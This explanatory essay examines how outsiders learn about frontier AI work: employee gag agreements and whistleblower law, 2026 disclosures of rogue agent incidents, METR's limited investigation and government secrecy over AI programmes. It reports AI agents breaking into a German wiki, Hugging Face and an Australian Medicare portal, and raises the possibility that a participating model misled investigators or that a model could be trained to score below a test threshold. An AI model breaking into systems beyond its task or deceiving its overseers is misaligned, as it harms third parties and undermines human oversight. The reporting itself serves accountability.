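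The public has this material because two very rich parties took a dispute over as much as $150 billion to a verdict. If they had settled in March, nobody would have testified. Most of the emails were about six to nine years old when OpenAI released them, so they couldn't help anyone judge what the company was doing in 2024. No comparable lawsuit seems to have exposed Google DeepMind's early years, so outsiders know much less about what its founders and Google said to each other.

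### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Employees know about more recent events than a court is likely to hear about. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. He had left because he doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it got close to AGI, and he expected to lose a stake that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

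Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise.

For outsiders, the worst part of the agreement was the ban on mentioning it. A former employee who says nothing may have nothing to report or may have signed the agreement, and before May 2024 few outsiders knew to consider the second possibility. Ronald Dye's model of silent companies centres on the same problem.

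Such terms also become more powerful as a company's value rises. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024 and at $1.25 trillion in its latest round, so an employee who had kept the same shares would now have far more to lose by refusing to sign. Even without a contract, people whose wealth is mostly in their employer's shares have a reason not to damage its reputation.

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two were from Google DeepMind. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff criticise openly, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential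 information about risks after other routes had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, since each employee would judge whether the other routes had failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the dangers the signatories worried about broke no law. A month later *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any reward for doing so.

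### Who the law protects now

California's SB 53 meets some of the letter's requests. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

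The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. These provisions don't protect an engineer on another team who discovers a problem, or a safety researcher who calls a newspaper.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors as well as employees and would stop companies from making staff sign away its protections. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Existing federal law does protect staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's employees gained some protection when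 it went public. An employee who reported a dangerous experiment that had cost shareholders nothing would find it difficult to rely on that law.

The European Union goes furthest in protecting whistleblowers. Its general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and it protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. These measures may be of little help to someone whose employer and contract are in San Francisco.

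### How three incidents came out

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI repeatedly got into other people's computer systems. The public learned about the following three cases in different ways.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a German programming wiki | From mid-May, for about two months | Weeks before September, by its employees' account | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
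| An agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | By September 24 | OpenAI searched its old test runs and told the agency |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's part on July 21 | Hugging Face announced it |

OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on July 17, the day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on July 19 led staff to find evidence the next day that their own agents were responsible. OpenAI admitted in its August 26 report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

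OpenAI kept quiet for longer about the wiki, DseWiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there, and that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company, which the researchers took as a sign that its staff had found out.

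Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published. It denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, a narrower claim than the employees', which was about executives. It said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). By September 9, researchers had traced the agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

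Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission, however, confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when. EU law may have required that report.

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody in Australia had noticed, and the public knows about the break-in because OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI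 wrote that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

The prime minister's office heard about the break-in 92 days after it happened and nine days after the email. OpenAI knew within 54 days of the break-in, then took at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The dates are public because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it in November. A private company would not have had to publish its emails about the same break-in.

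### What the number of incidents means

CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reported that sources had told Reuters as early as July that OpenAI's review was turning up more incidents. OpenAI published six on September 16, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). It was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. It rated two of them "critical" but had not found or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

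Anthropic disclosed its own incidents that summer, and both companies later admitted that events had gone further than they first said, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. METR has documented 44 cases across the major developers. These counts don't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records, and a company that searched less would have fewer to report. Incidents that affect somebody else's computers are also more likely to become public, because the victim may notice. If an agent misbehaves entirely inside the company, outsiders depend on the company, or an employee willing to take a risk, to disclose it.

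### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can see such internal events without a leak, but only if the company gives them access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, which left out a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued until July 19. Their task did not include judging OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to rely heavily on AI to read these,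 including an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI also commented on the report's tone and emphasis, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's later report on Anthropic included a similar statement, though Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

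OpenAI decided what METR could look at and had the final say on which unpublished facts it could disclose, though OpenAI could not make METR say something false. METR also needs good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators. It acknowledged that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage.

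Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which limits the auditors' independence. But the law requires a listed company to have an audit, the company can't edit the auditor's opinion, and an auditor who can't get the necessary records can refuse to approve the accounts. The most METR can do is tell readers that something is missing, and a company that dislikes the result can choose not to invite it again.

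METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. No American law gives an evaluator that right. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Those experts would answer to the Commission, so a company could not end their work by withdrawing an invitation.

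## How governments can develop AI without disclosing it

A company that wants to keep its work secret relies on contracts with its staff and on the public having no right to ask about it. A government can also make disclosure a crime, pay for the work from a budget it publishes only as a total, and exempt itself from the laws that bind companies. American rules matter most because most leading AI companies are American, and those rules are also the best documented.

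### Classification and special access

A 2009 executive order lets American officials classify information if they can describe how its release would damage national security. Top Secret, the highest of the three levels, is for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The order covers scientific and technological matters, so it can cover AI. To get access, people must pass a background check and need the information for their work, and they can go to prison for leaking it.

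US officials can classify only information that the government produces, owns or controls. They could not simply mark Anthropic's own training methods Top Secret, although they could classify the results if Anthropic did similar work under a government contract. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons, whose design is secret by law no matter who works it out, but it has passed no such law for AI.

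A special access programme has tighter rules than those for other classified information, usually including a list of the individuals who may know about it. The Defense Department acknowledges some of these programmes but keeps their details secret, and it does not admit that others exist. Most staff on a large programme may know only about their own part of the work.

### Budgets published as totals

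Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the main American intelligence budget in the 2024 financial year and $29.8 billion for a separate military intelligence budget. The government publishes these totals after each year ends, but does not show how the agencies divided the money. Published defence budgets also list some amounts labelled only as classified programmes.

Outsiders have seen one detailed breakdown of the US intelligence budget, because Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked it. *The Washington Post* reported in 2013 that the main intelligence budget that year was $52.6 billion, and later that $79.7 million had gone to a research programme called Penetrating Hard Targets. The programme included an attempt to build a quantum computer that could break codes. The documents suggested that the NSA was not ahead of university laboratories. The programme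 took about 0.15% of the budget, so nobody could have found it from the totals.

A frontier AI programme would be much harder to fit into the intelligence budget. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of the main intelligence budget for 2024. An agency could spend that much only if other agencies received much less or the published total rose sharply, though outsiders would not know why it rose.

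### Contracts, patents and company accounts

The Defense Department signed its 2025 deals with AI companies as "other transactions", contracts that are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Congress created them to attract companies that dislike government accounting requirements. If a prototype succeeds, the department can often order more without a new competition. The department does not have to release, for five years, proposals and technical information that a company submitted in confidence.

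Even ordinary contracts can go unnoticed. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million deal with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch that people could find in the federal procurement database only by logging in with a government account. Contracts this small cannot pay for a frontier model, but they indicate which agencies are working with which companies.

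Stock market rules also let a listed company leave classified information out of its public filings. If an agency head with authority from the president directs a company in writing to help with a national security matter, the company is excused from the usual duty to keep accurate books on that work. The agency must report such directives to the congressional intelligence committees each year. Anthropic's accounts are therefore weaker evidence about any secret work for the government than about its commercial business.

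The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US patent office withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, even if the applicant has never taken government money. The office can renew the order every year. More than 6,000 orders were in force in 2023. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for his cipher device. The government withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested. These orders probably matter less for AI, since companies tend to keep their best training methods secret instead of patenting them.

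Someone who suspects a secret programme can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may refuse to say whether it has any. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) established this kind of answer in the 1970s, when journalists asked about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not. Even when an agency releases records, they may be useless. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that a request about a contract worth a little over $100,000 produced page after page of redactions.

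### Who is still informed

Even the most secret American programmes need money from Congress, so at least a few of its members should know about them. The Defense Department must report on its special access programmes every year to the committees that oversee and fund it, and notify them 30 days before it starts a new one. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive the full report and tell only the chair and the senior minority-party member of each committee, usually about eight people in total. Intelligence agencies must keep one committee in each chamber "fully and currently informed" of their activities.

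These members of Congress can ask questions and refuse funding, but they can't tell voters what they have learned and often can't consult independent experts. This is a serious limitation for AI, because eight politicians would struggle to judge whether a training run is safe, even though they might be able to judge whether a spy satellite is worth its price.

### Britain, China and the European exemption

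Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover its intelligence agencies, and other departments may withhold any information the agencies supplied. The government publishes the agencies' budget as a single total. A parliamentary committee can see classified material, but the prime minister nominates its members and can remove sensitive passages from its reports. British law also allows secrecy orders on patents.

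China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, explicitly covers science and technology. Its legislature approves a total defence budget but has no opposition parties to ask what the money is for. The Chinese military still publishes some of its purchases. CSET went through about 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. Those records are good evidence that the military was buying AI, but they exclude any purchases it chose not to advertise.

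The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. A company that sold the same system to civilian customers would have to follow the Act for those sales. California's SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and a state generally can't regulate federal agencies anyway. The newer disclosure laws would therefore reveal almost nothing about a secret government programme, and they often wouldn't cover a company's military work either.

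### Buying, adapting and training

Buying an AI model, adapting one and training a new one require very different resources, and the evidence for each differs too. Secret government work on AI is therefore not necessarily a sign of a secret AGI programme.

| Activity | What a government needs | Public evidence from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or testing a company's model | A contract and secure computers to run the model on | Plentiful |
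| Adapting a company's model for secret networks | The company's help or the model's weights, suitable data and some compute | Contract documents, partly disputed |
| Training a frontier model in secret | Tens of thousands of chips for months, many experiments and expert staff | None, though official policy allows it |

The best evidence on government purchases of AI comes from a Freedom of Information lawsuit by The Intercept, a news site. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the more than 400 pages it obtained. They concern deals that the Defense Department signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses such as logistics, intelligence and warfare. The department had announced the deals with few details. The documents show that all four deals provided for the department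 and the company to share information with each other, but many pages are heavily redacted.

By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from seven companies in classified work. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) names OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, the start-up Reflection, and Google, which had signed earlier that week. More than 1.3 million defence staff had used the department's AI portal, according to a report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was left out because, by its account, the department refused to rule out using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The public knows about these negotiations largely because they failed. The administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February,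 and a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

The US government also used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in its own classified systems. On June 23 an official told a reporter that the model had found some, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The testing became public because that official chose to talk about it. It is not evidence that the government was building a model of its own.

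### Making a model refuse less

Models built for the public refuse many requests that a military might make, so armed forces have a reason to want adapted versions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models designed for national security, with "minimal refusal rates".

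OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase about refusals, and that the signed contract did not contain that phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The government had not supplied the correct version when The Intercept published its article in September.

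The phrase about refusals is therefore in doubt, but there is stronger evidence that OpenAI agreed to adapt models. The version signed on February 27, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out. It also lets OpenAI place its engineers with military units. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that these engineers will have security clearances, as will some of its safety researchers. If those researchers find a problem in this work, they may be unable to tell colleagues without clearances.

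Chinese military researchers have adapted a foreign model without a contract. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some from China's main military academy, had built a tool for military intelligence from a version of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could download. The researchers had described the tool in an academic paper. The model was small by the standards of the time, and adapting it took much less compute than training a frontier model from scratch.

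### Has any government secretly trained a frontier model?

No public document or credible leak appears to show that a government has done this. The 2020 survey found no large government AGI project, but it was poorly suited to finding a classified one. Glenn wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* that "government classified funding into AGI is unknown", and it remains unknown.

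American policy allows such a programme. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs national security agencies to rely mainly on commercial or open-source AI. They may develop AI themselves where security or the nature of a mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum also calls for a plan for high-security advanced AI computing sites, and for a classified annex by early September. An agency would need sites like these whether it wanted to train its own model or only to run OpenAI's models on secret data.

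The known contracts are too small to pay for an independent frontier programme. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip and 30% utilisation, $200 million buys about 10²⁶ operations, enough for one large training run but not for the experiments and staff it requires. A secret programme would therefore need other funding, which could come from the classified budget or from a company that does some of the work at its own expense and shares the result.

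### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is the usual example of a huge programme that a democracy kept secret. The US Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. It employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, most of them construction workers, and more than 500,000 in total.

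Very few Manhattan Project workers knew what they were building. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that a few dozen people in the country had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. The army kept workers from discussing their jobs with each other, and a government office asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy.

Congress paid for the Manhattan Project mostly without knowing what it was. The money came from army accounts with vague names until February 1944, when War Secretary Henry Stimson briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives because he needed more money. He briefed a few senators in June. Harry Truman was then a senator leading an inquiry into waste in war spending. He had asked about a vast plant in Washington State in 1943, but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. Officials did not brief him fully until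 he became president in April 1945. Soviet intelligence, which had spies inside the project, knew much more about it than almost anyone in Congress.

The Manhattan Project benefited from conditions that a secret AGI programme would not have today. At its peak it cost about 0.4% of the country's annual output, but only about 1% of wartime federal spending. Today, 0.4% of output would be roughly $125 billion a year, which is more than both American intelligence budgets for 2024 combined, though less than Alphabet plans to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Wartime censorship and patriotism also discouraged people from asking questions. The government had to keep the secret for only about three years, and it published an official history of the science within a week of bombing Hiroshima.

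### A discovery Britain kept for 24 years

Research can stay secret much longer if it needs only a few people and no factories. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973.

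In Cocks's method, the person receiving messages picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes. A computer can multiply them in almost no time, but finding them from a large enough product would take longer than anyone could wait. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a different method in 1974. Both methods are now known as forms of public-key cryptography, which protects much of the traffic on the internet.

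GCHQ told the NSA and kept the discovery from the public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea independently in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found a method almost identical to Cocks's in 1977, four years after he did. GCHQ revealed its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It had kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years but had made little practical use of its four-year lead.

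An AGI programme has to keep both kinds of secret. A better training method might fit on a few pages, as Cocks's did, and a handful of people could keep it secret until someone else discovered it. The computers that use it resemble the Manhattan Project's factories. Better algorithms make it easier to hide a programme meant only to match last year's best models, but staying ahead of the companies would still take a great deal of hardware.

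### Calls for a state-led project

Some people want the US government to run an AGI programme openly, or at least to announce that it has one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It suggested long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies, so private firms would still do much of the work. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take over the leading effort by 2027 or 2028, because companies could not protect such a dangerous technology from foreign spies.

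Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a US government project to build superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected China to notice it and respond with sabotage or a crash programme of its own. Their objection also applies to a secret project if rivals find out about it, and the discovery may alarm them more than a project listed in a public budget would. Another concern is that a government that controlled the most capable AI would face fewer outside checks on its use, especially at home.

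The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a public state-led programme. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department runs the mission, which aims to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under NSPM-11, the department must also use the mission for national security work, some of which will presumably be secret.

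In October 2025 the Energy Department also announced plans for Solstice, a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The chips would provide as much compute as about 230,000 H100s, around an eighth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 30% utilisation, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days. The laboratory would have enough compute for a large training run, but not for the stream of experiments that the companies carry out. Its staff would also have to get time on a computer that many scientists share.

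### A testing framework withheld in full

The government may release little even about a programme it has announced, as the dispute over how it tests companies' models shows. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to create a secret test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together.

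The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days later, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that nobody had used on an AI model before, and it lifted the restrictions on June 30. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline the voluntary tests. The Center for American Progress called the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

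Officials finished the framework for these tests by August 1 but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were subject to the tests, had reviewed a draft. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It alleged that Congress, which was supposed to oversee the agencies, had not seen the framework either.

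The White House science office responded quickly to the lawsuit, releasing 132 pages by September 15. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything was blacked out, apart from signs that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies in a related security clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for both programmes.

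On October 30 the government withheld every record it had found in response, 30 documents totalling 60 pages. It did have to provide a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31 but not what its rules require.

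One reason the government gave for withholding the framework was the exemption for classified information, although a White House official had said in August that the framework was unclassified. A few passages may be classified, or officials may have classified the document later. But agencies must normally release any part of a document that they can separate from the secret parts, and the government maintained that no part of these 60 pages qualified. A judge can read the documents in private to check, but American courts usually defer to the government on national security.

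### The case for secrecy

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, the White House's explanation is that tests related to national security may contain classified information. This is a good reason to hide the tests themselves. A test of hacking skill may include unfixed security holes, and it could show foreign agencies which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. Developers who had seen a test could also train a model to score below the threshold.

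Protect Democracy accepts much of this. It says it wants only the procedure, the participants and the terms, not the classified tests or thresholds. It argues that researchers who study accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in can't tell whether the government tests for the same problems, and that secrecy would make it easy to favour some companies over others. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right made a similar request for the framework's release. In August an official had told reporters that the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. That remark explains the government's attitude but does not identify any harm from publication.

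Secrecy can also make the tests worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that government-funded research centres that already handle classified work check the tests, and that officials publish their criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres could check the tests without making them public. Publishing the criteria would disclose some information, but a list of qualifications seems unlikely to help a foreign spy.

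The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that developers may decline to take part or that the review may be too short to find the risks. If outsiders don't know who takes part, they can't tell whether a new model passed, failed or was never tested. Publishing the participants' names would answer part of that question without revealing anything about how the tests work.

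The case for secrecy is in some ways stronger for AI that the government builds or adapts for itself. An enemy that knew what a military model could do might prepare for it, and the weights would be worth stealing. But the government would then be developer, customer and safety inspector at once. NSPM-11 tells agencies to test the AI they use and to respect civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismissed the promises about rights as "lip service". Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right, because much of the evidence will be classified. Congress could ask independent experts with security clearances to examine the most capable of these systems and report to its committees. The few members who know about a programme would then at least have something more reliable than the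 agency's own account.

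## Whether a secret government AGI programme would be detected

The lack of public signs of a secret government AGI programme is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed one. That depends mostly on the programme's size. A programme trying to lead the field would need computing power on the scale of OpenAI's, which was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A programme aiming only to match models a year or two old would need far fewer chips and would be much harder to detect.

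A foreign intelligence service may know about a programme for years without telling anyone, so a programme that rival governments have detected can still be secret from the public.

### What a programme leaves behind

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether a country is complying with an AI agreement. Five work without the country's consent: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Some of this evidence is visible even to people with no secret sources.

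| What the programme needs | Foreign intelligence services | Researchers using public sources | The country's own citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Customs data, payments, informants at suppliers | Chip makers' accounts, shipment records, smuggling trials | Longer waits for other buyers |
| Power | Grid data obtained by spying | Permits, grid operators' plans | New power lines and substations |
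| Cooling | Heat in infrared images | Fans and cooling towers in commercial satellite images | Noise and water use |
| Buildings | Detailed images taken over months | Land records, building permits | Construction jobs, closed-off sites |
| Researchers | Recruited insiders, intercepted messages | Experts who stop publishing | Colleagues who leave and can't say where they are going |

Chip production is a good place to start looking for a secret programme, because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare the number of AI chips produced, 20.2 million, with the number whose owners are known, 15.7 million. They thought that further work could identify most of the other owners and leave about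 a million chips unexplained. That would be enough for a very large programme, but those chips may not all belong to the same owner.

The smuggling of AI chips into China shows how much hardware can move without outsiders seeing it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000, less than half the median. Outsiders therefore knew about large-scale smuggling but could not account for most of the chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only about $13.4 million in total.

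A secret programme's power demand would stand out more in countries with less generating capacity. According to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's capacity and 90% of Britain's. A one-gigawatt programme would therefore take about 3% of British capacity, which grid operators could hardly overlook. The share would be much smaller in the United States or China.

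Equipment shortages might also be a clue to a secret programme. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report suggesting that longer waits for Chinese transformers and generators would mean China was diverting them to its own programme. Such delays are weak evidence, because a boom in ordinary data centres also causes them.

The people involved may be the hardest part of a secret programme to hide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors that companies had named for well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts probably exclude the people who built and maintained the data centres.

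When researchers stop publishing on a subject, that can be a clue to a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The same clue would be weaker in AI today, since the leading companies already keep their best methods secret.

### Estimates of what observers would find

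Koopmanschap and Barten also asked how small a data centre must be to go unnoticed. A data centre of about 10,000 H100 equivalents, or 10 megawatts, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. They cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

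That was a single study of data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that if a state were hiding one, observers could not rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they expected the larger ones to be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting hidden sites than public research suggests.

Outsiders who found a large electrical load would still have to work out whether it belonged to an AI programme. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which was probably too low. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

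*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a training run spread over hundreds of small sites, each with as few as 16 H100s. Such a site would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, the same as 20 American homes. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use roughly that much power or more, but very few use it so evenly. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six typically had a monthly average above 90% of their peak.

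Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, about 4,000 illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing electricity, each drawing roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity it sent down its lines with the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

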